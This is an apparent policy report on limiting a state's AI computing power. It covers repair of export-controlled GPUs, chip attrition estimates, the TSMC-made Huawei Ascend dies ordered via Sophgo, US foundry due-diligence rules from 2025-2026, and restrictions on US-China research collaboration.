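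Firmware, the low-level software inside a device, could cause more trouble. Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware that carries the company's digital signature, so local engineers can't simply write their own fix for a bug. In Meta's cluster, a firmware bug stopped storage drives from saving data and caused a growing number of failures. Technicians can replace a faulty drive, but any drive with the same firmware may develop the same fault. A similar bug in the GPUs could disable many at once, and a good repair workshop and identical spares would be of little help.

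Large operators can fix other software themselves, and foreign governments can't easily take that skill away. The Beam system's developers found that a bug in NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, made failed network cards look like jobs that had simply stopped. Nvidia publishes the library's source code, and Meta runs a version it has modified. ByteDance built its own system for finding and isolating faulty machines, and kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive 97 per cent of the time.

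Losing outside repair would do even less harm to a state that uses chips designed at home. Huawei, for example, can repair its own processors in China and write their firmware and drivers. It would still need replacement memory, much of which has come from abroad.

### What the rules allow

American law allows some repair of advanced AI chips in China through licence exceptions, which let an exporter send a controlled item without applying for a licence if the shipment meets certain conditions. The December 2025 text of BIS's *Part 740* left two relevant exceptions open for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. RPL covers servicing and replacement parts, and TSU covers the software and technical information needed to operate a product, including updates. Neither exception covers a smuggled H100, because both require that the hardware reached its present location lawfully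 and that its owner still uses it lawfully, as the law firm Wiley explained in *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

RPL also requires that each new part replace a broken or worn one, that the old part be destroyed or returned, and that the new part not improve the machine. Suppliers may top up a stock of spares that BIS authorised with the original sale, but they may not create a new stock. They may also replace a whole machine that proves defective, but not one that has worn out. The exception can therefore keep lawfully bought servers running for years, but it does not let the owner renew the fleet.

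BIS allows no repair exception for China on many of the chipmaking machines it controls, so American rules are already stricter about servicing fabs than about repairing data centres. Neither RPL nor TSU overrides the Entity List. Exporters also can't use either exception for Russia, Iran or North Korea unless the sanctions rules for that country specifically permit it.

The November 2026 rule on remote access changed Part 740 again. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) names two licence exceptions that the rule removed. RPL and TSU are not among them, so both appear to remain in force. But the rule may restrict repairs in data centres outside China that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new licence requirement covers the chips and related software and technology. A replacement H100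 for a data centre above the limit would seem to need a licence. Existing data centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence for the service they provide, or they may "face future export restrictions".

The United States already withholds official repair from the smuggled chips, and local workshops have emerged in response to fix them. It could also cut off repair for chips that it allowed China to buy, since BIS can suspend or revoke a licence exception without notice. This would mainly affect Nvidia's H200, which Washington began allowing into China in 2026 while still barring the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. According to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), American conditions have held up H200 shipments, and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to buy. Unless sales grow, China may have few H200s for a repair cutoff to affect.

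### Wear and obsolescence

A simple formula shows how much repair matters over several years:

S(t) = S₀ × (1 − f(1 − r))^*t*

The number of chips still working depends on the share that fails each year and the share of those failures that technicians can repair. If 9 per cent of working chips fail each year and none are repaired, about 62,000 of an initial 100,000 remain after five years. If technicians repair 70 per cent of the failures, the yearly loss falls to 2.7 per cent and about 87,000 remain.

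The next table adds a lower failure rate, which assumes that about four-fifths of the GPU faults in the Llama 3 run did no lasting harm, and a higher one, which is the rate from Titan.

| Chips failing each year | Left after five years, no repair | 70% of failures repaired | 90% of failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 90,000 | 97,000 | 99,000 |
| 9% | 62,000 | 87,000 | 96,000 |
| 30% | 17,000 | 62,000 | 86,000 |

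Repair makes a great deal of difference if chips fail as often as Titan's did, but little if they rarely fail. The existing repair trade seems able to handle a fleet of 100,000 chips. If 9 per cent failed in the first year, technicians would have to fix about 6,300 chips to repair 70 per cent of the failures, and the two Shenzhen firms together claimed they could repair 8,400 a year. A fleet of a million chips would need ten times as many repairs, which would probably strain the whole trade as it stood in 2025.

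The formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, so it probably underestimates losses. Reuters' sources said failure rates were rising among H100s and A100s that had run around the clock for years. If the rate doubled from 9 to 18 per cent in the fourth and fifth years, about 51,000 chips would still work without repairs, and about 82,000 if 70 per cent of failed chips were repaired. Repairers might also succeed less often as they used up salvaged parts.

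Old chips fall behind new ones faster than they break. If the speed of the best new chip doubles every two years, then after five years it will be 5.7 times as fast as the chips in the original fleet. If all 100,000 of those still worked, they would do the work of about 17,700 new ones. If 9 per cent failed each year and none were repaired, the survivors would do the work of 11,000 new chips. If 70 per cent of the failed chips were repaired, the fleet would do the work of 15,400. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival therefore gains more by refusing to sell it new chips than by refusing to repair its old ones.

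Obsolescence helps less if the goal is to stop a state from training a dangerous model at all, because faster chips elsewhere don't slow the old ones down. A training run that took 100 days on the full fleet would take about 160 days on the 62,000 chips still working without repair. Better methods also reduce the computing a given model needs, by a factor of three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty. If that continued for five years, the 62,000 chips could train a model in 100 days that would have needed about 150 times the original fleet at the start.

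## Can foundries tell who their chips are for?

A state that designs its own AI chips but cannot make them well at home has to order them from a foreign foundry. The foundry can refuse a forbidden customer only if it knows who the order is for. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had failed to recognise orders for Huawei and had made large numbers of the main component of Huawei's leading AI processor, years after American rules had forced it to stop working for the company.

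### What a foundry knows about an order

A customer sends the foundry a layout file describing the shapes on every layer of the chip. The foundry checks that its machines can print those shapes and prepares the masks. It therefore knows the exact area of the die, the manufacturing process and the number of wafers. It also knows how many transistors the process fits into a square millimetre, so it can estimate how many the die contains.

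The foundry knows much less about what the chip will do. The design file contains billions of unlabelled shapes. A large block repeated many times may suggest an AI processor, but it doesn't show how fast the finished chip will run. BIS acknowledged in its foundry rule of January 2025 that performance is hard to judge from a design file. It added that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the file at all.

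A foundry that also does the packaging learns how many dies go into each processor and whether high-bandwidth memory sits beside them. It doesn't learn this if the customer sends the wafers to an outside packaging company. A customer could order a die that looks modest on its own and have a packager join two of them into a processor that exceeds the limits.

The final buyer's identity is the hardest thing for a foundry to check. The foundry's customer may be the chip's designer, a design-service company ordering for the designer, or a front for someone else. After packaging, the chips may pass through a server maker and a distributor before reaching the final buyer. The foundry has no contract with most of these companies and little reason to communicate with them.

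Until 2025 foundries relied heavily on what customers told them. BIS had given them one technical warning sign in October 2023, when it said that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory was probably a restricted AI chip. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so 50 billion would fill a die of roughly 550 mm². A designer who kept the die to 500 mm², or had another company add the memory, would not have met those criteria. BIS later acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed its performance limit.

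### Sophgo and the Ascend 910B

TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 processor, which came out in 2019. The United States then extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company in September 2020. When Huawei later released the Ascend 910B, outsiders assumed that SMIC had made it.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, examined a Huawei 910B and concluded that TSMC had made its die, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, Clarke reported in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so screening its name would have turned up nothing. It also had ties to Bitmain, a large maker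 of cryptocurrency mining equipment. Mining companies order large numbers of advanced chips, so a big order from a company tied to Bitmain may have looked ordinary.

Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it had sent TSMC a detailed report of its own investigation. TrendForce noted that at first nobody outside the companies could explain how the die had reached Huawei. The following spring, according to TechSpot, two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. The physical match is strong evidence that TSMC made the dies, but the account of how they reached Huawei relies on anonymous sources and contradicts Sophgo's denial.

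Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The word "chips" in the headline could mislead, because a die is only part of a processor. Huawei's 910B uses one die, and its successor, the 910C, uses two. CSIS also wrote of "shell companies", so Sophgo may not have been the only channel.

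BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (TrendForce, 2025) also covered the story. Even a large fine would not recover the dies already in China.

Huawei was still using TSMC-made dies a year after TSMC stopped shipping them. In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding the dies in several samples of the 910C, along with older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Dies can be stored for years, so a customer who expects to be found out has reason to order early and stockpile them.

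### From wafers to accelerators

Some arithmetic shows how many AI processors, or accelerators, a foundry order can yield. Suppose each die has an area of 665 mm², about the size commonly reported for the 910B's. The number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter *d* is roughly

π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*)

where *A* is the area of one die. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by the area of a die gives 106. The other term removes 26 for the incomplete dies around the edge, which leaves 80.

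Some of the 80 will contain a fatal defect. In the simplest model, the share that work is

e^(−*A* × *D*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is also in square centimetres. At 0.1 defects, a plausible figure for a mature process at TSMC, 51 per cent of the dies work. At 0.24 defects only 20 per cent do. Large dies suffer most because each one is more likely to contain a defect.

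The table follows an order of 10,000 wafers. It assumes that each accelerator uses two dies, that packaging ruins a tenth of the accelerators, and that a finished one is 0.8 times as fast as an H100, which roughly matches the 910C's advertised speed.

| Stage | 51% of dies work | 20% of dies work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Whole dies | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Working dies | 410,000 | 160,000 |
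| Pairs of dies | 205,000 | 80,000 |
| Finished accelerators | 185,000 | 72,000 |
| H100 equivalents | 148,000 | 58,000 |

The same figures allow a rough check of the 2 million die estimate. At 41 working dies per wafer, TSMC would have needed about 49,000 wafers. If it charged $10,000 for each, a typical price for 7 nm, the orders were worth about $490 million. According to TechSpot, American law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. The maximum would then be about $980 million, close to the penalty that Reuters reported. The match may be partly luck. If the die was nearer 450 mm², as the original Ascend 910's was, TSMC would have needed only about half as many wafers, and the maximum fine would no longer match the reported penalty unless the price per wafer was higher.

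If 2 million dies all went into 910Cs, they would make about 900,000 accelerators, more than four times the number of AI chips the American government expected Huawei to make in all of 2025. Those accelerators would be equivalent to about 720,000 H100s. Yet 49,000 wafers is only about 0.3 per cent of TSMC's yearly output. It is a larger share of TSMC's 7 nm production, but not large enough to stand out by size alone.

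### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS issued its new rule less than three months after the teardown. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, links the rule to the teardown and describes foundries as a back door that the rule was meant to close. BIS's main change was to rely more on facts a foundry can verify, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, and less on what the customer says the chip can do.

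The foundry first checks how the chip is made. If a logic chip is made at 16 or 14 nm or finer, or has transistors that rise above the flat surface of the silicon, the foundry must presume that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The presumption also covers phone processors and car chips made this way. The foundry then needs whatever licence an AI chip would need, unless it can use one of three ways to disprove the presumption.

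**The designer is trusted.** BIS published a list of 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese company MediaTek. It also created a category of "authorised" designers for companies it had not yet vetted. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country in groups A:1 and A:5 (which cover most American allies), have no parent in China or any other arms-embargoed country, and give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Since 13 April 2026, it has also had to apply for approved status, and its authorisation lapses 180 days after it applies.

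If the foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

**An approved company packages the chip.** It can make the same attestation, under the same limits. BIS approved 24 companies for this, including Amkor, ASE and Samsung, and none of the 24 was Chinese.

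The transistor limit applies to the whole package, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting a large processor into several dies. The foundry calculates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the standard transistor density of the process and adding up the results. At 7 nm, 30 billion transistors take up about 330 mm², half the size of the die in the example above. At 16 nm, the density is low enough that even the largest single die a lithography machine can print would stay under the limit.

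Foundries must also report to BIS every quarter on their authorised designers, giving each one's name and address, the products and the quantities sold. They submit a vetting form with questions about whether the company is genuine, whether any party is on an American restricted list, and whether there are signs of a front, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. If an answer is worrying, the foundry must investigate before it ships.

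Chinese designers could never be approved or authorised, but under the rule they could still lawfully use TSMC by ordering a smaller chip and having the foundry or an approved packager vouch for it. CSIS advised them to move to approved packagers outside China. TSMC had reportedly stopped shipping orders packaged at Chinese plants, even when the packager was approved. CSIS also noted that a harmless 16 nm chip could be refused export if nobody trustworthy would attest to its performance.

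The presumption had a weakness outside China, because it settled only what kind of chip the foundry was exporting, while the licence requirement depended on the destination. BIS had written the rule to work with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for AI chips worldwide, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. After that, a foundry could apparently deliver a presumed AI chip to an unknown designer in Singapore without a licence, because Singapore was not among the 40 or so countries for which BIS still required one.

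It is also unclear how thoroughly BIS enforced the rest. A member of the House of Representatives urged the government to make chipmakers carry out their checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. CSIS had doubted from the start that BIS could process and check so much information.

### What changed in November 2026

The rule of 19 November 2026 is better known for restricting rented computing, but it also removed much of Chinese chip designers' remaining access to foundries. They can no longer rely on the foundry or an approved packager to attest that their chips are small. The same applies to designers in the other countries that already needed licences for AI chips, and in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review explains that designers in all these places generally have to be approved or authorised themselves.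 Foundries have to check both where the designer is and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid the restriction by opening an office in Germany.

BIS also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for restricted AI chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorised. This covers the Singapore case above, since the destination no longer matters. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the aim more bluntly as stopping Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. 이 expects the loss of the packagers' fast track to hurt Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies.

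The rule also covers purchases made on someone else's behalf. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now says this has always included cases where the Chinese entity was the direct or indirect buyer, wherever the chips went, according to Holland & Knight. On that reading, a foundry shipping to a front company in another country needed a licence if the chips were really for Huawei, but the foundry still has to find out who the chips are for.

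TSMC responded quickly, telling customers it would halt some orders at 16 nm and finer unless they obtained American licences. Chinese designers will mostly be limited to 28 and 40 nm, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which also reports the halted orders. They also lose access to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A 28 nm process fits only a fraction as many transistors into the same area as a 7 nm one, so an AI chip made that way would be slow and use a lot of electricity.

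Companies with no connection to AI or China have also been affected. TSMC paused several shipments to check them, including some for designers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. A source quoted there said the delays would affect phone processors, self-driving systems, and start-ups in many Asian countries. Foundries had worked under the 16 nm presumption since January 2025, although the article treats it as new. They had lost two of the usual ways to rebut it. Holland & Knight notes that companies in Israel, an American partner with many chip designers, cannot become "authorised", so any that lack approval face immediate disruption.

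### Would either rule have stopped the Sophgo order?

TSMC should have refused the Sophgo order because of the chip's speed alone, even if it had never heard of a connection to Huawei. The 910B is usually reported to perform about 320 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives a total processing performance of 5,120, above the limit of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023. From then on, TSMC needed a licence to send such a chip to any customer in China.

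The 2025 rule addresses this failure. Sophgo's die was made at 7 nm, so TSMC would have had to presume that it was a restricted chip. Sophgo was Chinese, so it could not have been approved or authorised. At 665 mm², the die would have had about 60 billion transistors, and even a 450 mm² die would have had 40 billion, so a packager could not truthfully have attested that it was under the 30 billion limit. TSMC would have had to apply for a licence or knowingly break the rule.

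The vetting form would probably have been less useful than the rule. Sophgo was a real company that sold its own chips and was on no restricted list, so it could have answered most questions truthfully. The rule would have stopped the order because of the chip's characteristics and Sophgo's nationality. This suggests that the controls depend more on the vetting form when a front company is better at hiding its nationality.

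| Who places the order | Rule of January 2025 | With the November 2026 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sophgo, for a large 7 nm die | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Chinese designer, for a 300 mm² die at 7 nm within the performance limit, packed by an approved company | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| A front in Singapore with no visible Chinese parent, for a large 7 nm die delivered there | Apparently no licence once BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule | Licence needed |
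| A front in Taiwan or Europe that hides its Chinese owner | Order goes ahead if the front is accepted as authorised | Order goes ahead if the front is accepted as authorised |

The last case is the hardest to prevent. Since April 2026 such a company has had to apply to BIS for approval, which exposes it to a government investigation. But it can be authorised for 180 days while BIS considers the application, and a wafer takes several months to make. It might therefore receive one large batch before BIS reached a decision. A batch of 10,000 wafers, with 41 working dies each, would be enough for 185,000 accelerators. The foundry would have to report the sale, though perhaps only after shipping the chips.

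Comparing chip layouts is a simpler check that might have exposed Sophgo. TechInsights noticed that the die in the 910B closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had manufactured. TSMC could in principle compare each new layout with those of customers it is no longer allowed to serve. BIS has not required this, and contracts protecting customers' designs might prevent it. A determined designer could also rearrange the layout, though this would take time and sacrifice some performance. Still, the comparison would not depend on the customer's honesty, and a foundry could make it before producing any wafers.

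### Phytium, Baikal and MCST

Before the Sophgo case, governments had cut state-linked processor designers off from TSMC. These companies made general-purpose processors rather than AI accelerators, but depended on a foreign foundry in the same way.

In April 2021 the United States put the Chinese chip designer Phytium on the Entity List, along with six other organisations that build or run supercomputers. The Commerce Department said all seven supported military modernisation. Phytium's chips, made by TSMC, had reportedly powered a supercomputer used for research on hypersonic missiles. The Foreign Direct Product Rule didn't yet apply to Phytium, so TSMC could probably have kept making at least some of the chips lawfully, but it reportedly stopped taking new orders.

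Phytium had ordered its chips through Alchip, a Taiwanese design-service company, and accounted for 39 per cent of Alchip's revenue in 2020. Alchip also halted its work for Phytium. The case shows that a foundry may receive a state customer's orders through an intermediary, although here the state customer's identity was no secret. American officials acted against Phytium by name, and both Taiwanese firms knew at once which orders to stop.

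Phytium survived, with stocks of finished chips and a protected market in Chinese government offices, and later released new processors for desktop computers and servers. It has not publicly named the foundry that makes them. A mainland foundry is the obvious candidate for at least some, since SMIC had been producing 14 nm chips since 2019.

The Russian companies Baikal Electronics and MCST, the designer of the Elbrus processors, had much worse alternatives to TSMC, which made their modern chips at 28 and 16 nm. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to all of Russia. Taiwan joined the sanctions, and TSMC stopped supplying both designers. Baikal had been about to start volume production of a 48-core server processor.

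MCST looked into moving production to Mikron, a Russian manufacturer whose established process was 90 nm. A 90 nm process fits very roughly a twentieth as many transistors into a given area as a 16 nm process, so MCST would have had to return to much simpler processors. Baikal worked on packaging chips in Russia, but in 2024 the Russian press reported that more than half of the chips packaged there were defective. Packaging is usually the easier part of chipmaking, so a country that struggles with it is a long way from making an AI accelerator.

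The Russian companies might have turned to SMIC for some of their older designs. In March 2022 Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, warned that Washington could in effect shut SMIC down if it supplied Russia in breach of the sanctions. SMIC needed American equipment, so it stood to lose more than a few small Russian orders were worth. A restricted country therefore can't assume that a foundry in another restricted country will supply it.

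### When the state has its own foundry

China can respond to the loss of TSMC by sending more work to SMIC, at a cost that depends largely on yield. In the example above, 10,000 wafers from a foundry where 51 per cent of dies work produce about 410,000 working dies. If only 20 per cent work at SMIC, it needs about 26,000 wafers to produce as many. If its yield rises to 40 per cent, it needs about 13,000. Refusing the foreign order therefore makes the chips more expensive and uses more of SMIC's machines and materials, but SMIC can still make them if it has enough spare capacity.

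The switch also takes time. Every foundry has its own rules for how close together the shapes on a chip may be, so a designer can't send TSMC's layout to SMIC. Engineers have to redo much of it, order new masks and test the results, which may take a year or more for a complex processor. Huawei has already done this, but companies that still relied on TSMC in November 2026 are only starting.

SMIC doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, and the Sophgo dies make its output harder to estimate from outside, because some of the Ascend chips Huawei sells contain stored dies made by TSMC. An estimate based on Huawei's sales includes those dies, while one based on SMIC's factories leaves them out. This may help explain why estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 ran from 200,000 AI chips to 800,000 or more.

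Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 is enough for about 800,000 two-die accelerators before packaging losses. Raising SMIC's yield from 20 to 40 per cent would halve the 100,000 wafers needed. The target may include dies left over from earlier years, yet it is still smaller than the 2 million dies that TSMC reportedly made for Huawei by mistake. One undetected customer at a leading foreign foundry may therefore have obtained more dies than China plans to produce domestically in a year, so policing foundries still matters a great deal while SMIC's output remains small.

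Denying access to foreign foundries will matter less as SMIC grows. Suppose a state gets 400,000 accelerators a year from abroad and makes 100,000 at home. Losing the foreign orders would cut its supply by 80 per cent. If home production later reached 800,000, losing them would cut it by a third. Denial may speed up this change, because Chinese designers who can no longer use TSMC have to take their business to SMIC, which helps pay for its expansion.

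In the short term, though, the extra customers could compete for SMIC's limited number of machines good enough for 7 nm work, because the November rule sends phone, car and AI chip designers to the same production lines. Even if the Chinese government gave AI chips priority, it would have to find enough high-bandwidth memory, which SMIC doesn't make. If each accelerator uses eight stacks, 800,000 accelerators need 6.4 million stacks. The memory that TechInsights found in the 910C came from South Korea.

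## Does cutting research ties slow state computing?

A state that depends on its own foundry needs engineers who can raise the foundry's yield and researchers who can train better models on the chips it makes. In China, many of these people have studied or worked abroad, or have published with foreigners. The United States has greatly tightened its limits on such contact since 2025. Economists and sociologists have measured how earlier limits affected papers, citations and careers, but no published study has measured their effect on how many chips a country makes.

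### Papers, know-how and people

Anyone with an internet connection can usually get published results, which include papers, patents, public code and the weights of AI models (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A paper on chipmaking may describe a new material or light source, but companies keep secret the many settings that let a fab use it at a profit. A paper on AI often contains the whole method, and if the weights are also public, another state can run the model without training it.

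Unpublished know-how stays mostly inside companies. Engineers write some of it down in process recipes and source code, and the rest exists only as skill. ASML trains service engineers for nearly a year before they work alone, and Gilli and colleagues describe one who noticed a coming breakdown by feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose. AI developers also have know-how, such as how to choose training data and what to do when a long run becomes unstable. But a team with enough chips can try many ideas in small runs lasting hours or days, while a fab may wait months to see how a process change affects finished chips.

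Trained people carry know-how across borders and can produce more of it. Someone who returns with a doctorate in computer science can be useful to an AI company at once. But someone with a new physics doctorate is less immediately useful to a fab than an engineer with ten years at TSMC, who knows which approaches the company tried and abandoned.

### What export and visa rules cover

The deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, and it mainly targets know-how. An exemption for fundamental research frees universities from most of it. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* traces this exemption to a Reagan administration directive. Technology arising from research intended for publication is free of these controls, even if a researcher comes from China, as long as nobody has accepted limits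 on the work for commercial or security reasons. The exemption does not cover a toolmaker's confidential drawings that a laboratory receives for a project.

BIS has also put Chinese universities and supercomputing centres on the Entity List. In February 2015 it listed the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the Chinese military university that designed the Tianhe supercomputers, and three centres that housed or planned such machines, to cut off their supply of American processors. A listing stops goods, software and controlled technology. After BIS listed the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020, its staff and students lost access to MATLAB, an American program that engineers use for calculations. But a listing alone doesn't forbid an American professor from writing a paper with someone at NUDT, as long as no controlled item changes hands.

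Visa rules can block researchers before they arrive. A US proclamation of May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. By that September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", but by August President Trump was saying that the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

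The US and Chinese governments have also narrowed their scientific cooperation. Their 1979 science agreement lapsed in August 2024 while they argued over its terms. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research between government agencies and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI and semiconductors. The agreement never governed what universities and companies do with their own money, so narrowing it probably has little direct effect on Chinese computing.

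Other countries mostly screen people or list institutions. Britain has long vetted foreign students in sensitive subjects and extended the vetting to researchers in 2021, with exemptions for close allies. Since 2022 Japan has treated sharing technology with some foreigners living there as an export if a foreign government has strong influence over them. In 2024 Canada stopped federal grants for sensitive research by anyone affiliated with about 100 named institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The Dutch government consulted in 2025 on a law to screen researchers. These rules matter for chipmaking because a student the United States turns away may otherwise learn the same things in Delft or Tokyo.

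### New conditions on American grants

American universities rely heavily on federal money, so the government can discourage collaboration that export law allows. The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions it considers a threat to research, called the Section 1286 list after the provision that created it. The July 2026 edition named 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026). Since the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves a listed institution, its employees or its equipment, according to the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself.

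In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon also barred funding for Chinese companies that it lists as military and for organisations with a record of stealing intellectual property. The American Institute of Physics reported that the memo ordered yearly spot checks of at least a quarter of the research awards that had no special security measures. A revised guide for officials then raised the number of lists of prohibited entities from four to 13, according to the University of Illinois' *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix*. The Pentagon still tells officials that a joint paper alone is not enough to refuse a grant.

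In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered audits of 30 universities, which led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP, describes all of these as terminated collaborations with "entities of concern". The Pentagon's own announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, also counts precautionary steps involving institutions that were not on any list of such entities. Neither source gives the number of actions that involved chip or AI projects.

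The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, announced a similar ban in July. From the 2027 fiscal year, it plans to stop funding work with organisations on 12 government lists, according to Ohio State University. USC (2026) says a project's lead researchers will also be unable to hold posts at listed organisations. A news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* says the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions.

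In May, the White House budget office (OMB) went further and proposed a rule for grants from every federal agency. Zhang's *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (2026) reports that the rule would bar collaboration with foreign adversaries and with any country under national-security restrictions, unless a law or a political appointee allowed it. A former White House science official told Zhang that the wording might even cover European allies that had faced limits on chip exports. Congress has blocked the rule until 11 December 2026, and AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) urges biologists to lobby for an extension. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress had few working days left and had not finished its spending bills.

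Congress has adopted narrower limits on research ties than some of its members proposed. In 2025 it left the SAFE Research Act out of the annual defence bill, according to AIP, after physicists and universities objected to the act's broad ban on grants to researchers "affiliated" with hostile foreign entities. It kept a narrower limit tied to the Section 1286 list, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. Another failed proposal would have made universities track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work for foreign entities of concern. That would have addressed the transfer of know-how more directly than a ban on joint papers, but it would also have been much more intrusive.

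John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, tried again in May 2026 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), or SIRA Act. It would ban using federal awards for research with an entity on any of 14 named lists, or with an individual "associated" with such an entity. Its definition of collaboration includes co-authorship, sharing data or software, and supervising students together. Agencies could waive the ban case by case. According to Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act*, the committee argues that a single rule is needed because researchers have hidden Chinese salaries and appointments from the agencies that fund them. But such researchers might also hide collaborations that the Act would ban.

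| Instrument | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deemed-export licences | Disclosure of controlled technology to foreign staff | Research meant for publication |
| Entity List | Equipment, software and controlled technology for listed laboratories | Joint papers that need none of these |
| Grant conditions | Joint work that uses the grant | Reading the other side's papers; much privately funded work |
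| Visa refusals | Study and work in the country | Study at home or elsewhere |

### Counting joint papers

The case for these restrictions relies heavily on counts of papers. In *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute searched an academic database for papers that Chinese military scientists had published with foreigners, and found 95 from 2007 and 734 from 2017. He also estimated that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad to study or do research over roughly that decade. Some of them had hidden their military affiliation.

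In 2022, a group of European newspapers and websites led by the Dutch outlet Follow the Money went through about 350,000 papers that European and Chinese researchers had written together since 2000. The group found nearly 3,000 with authors from Chinese military institutions, and more than 2,000 of those involved NUDT. In the United States, the House Select Committee counted about 1,400 papers from a recent two-year period that credited Pentagon funding and had Chinese co-authors. Just over half were linked to Chinese defence research organisations or companies.

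These searches establish that the contact took place, and NUDT's large share is relevant because it builds supercomputers. The searches are much weaker evidence about computing power, because they count a paper on radio signals the same as one on processor design and don't show who learned from whom. The European papers with military authors were also less than 1 per cent of the joint papers the journalists examined, so banning all of them would leave most scientific contact with China in place.

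A better study would start with a Chinese chip or supercomputer, identify the ideas its designers needed and trace where those ideas came from. This would be difficult from outside, and no such study seems to exist for China's AI chips.

### What the China Initiative did

The closest thing to an experiment is the China Initiative, a campaign of investigations and prosecutions that the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022, according to *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (2023). It was meant to stop the theft of technology for China, but many of the cases against academics were about undisclosed Chinese posts or money, and prosecutors dropped or lost several. Still, the campaign suddenly made it riskier for scientists in the United States to work with Chinese colleagues.

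In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?* (2023), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had previously published with Americans to other Chinese researchers, before and after the campaign began. Those with earlier American ties moved away from American partners, and the average quality of their papers and co-authors fell. The effect was larger for the most productive researchers and in fields where Americans dominated. This is decent evidence that cutting research ties can hurt the Chinese scientists involved.

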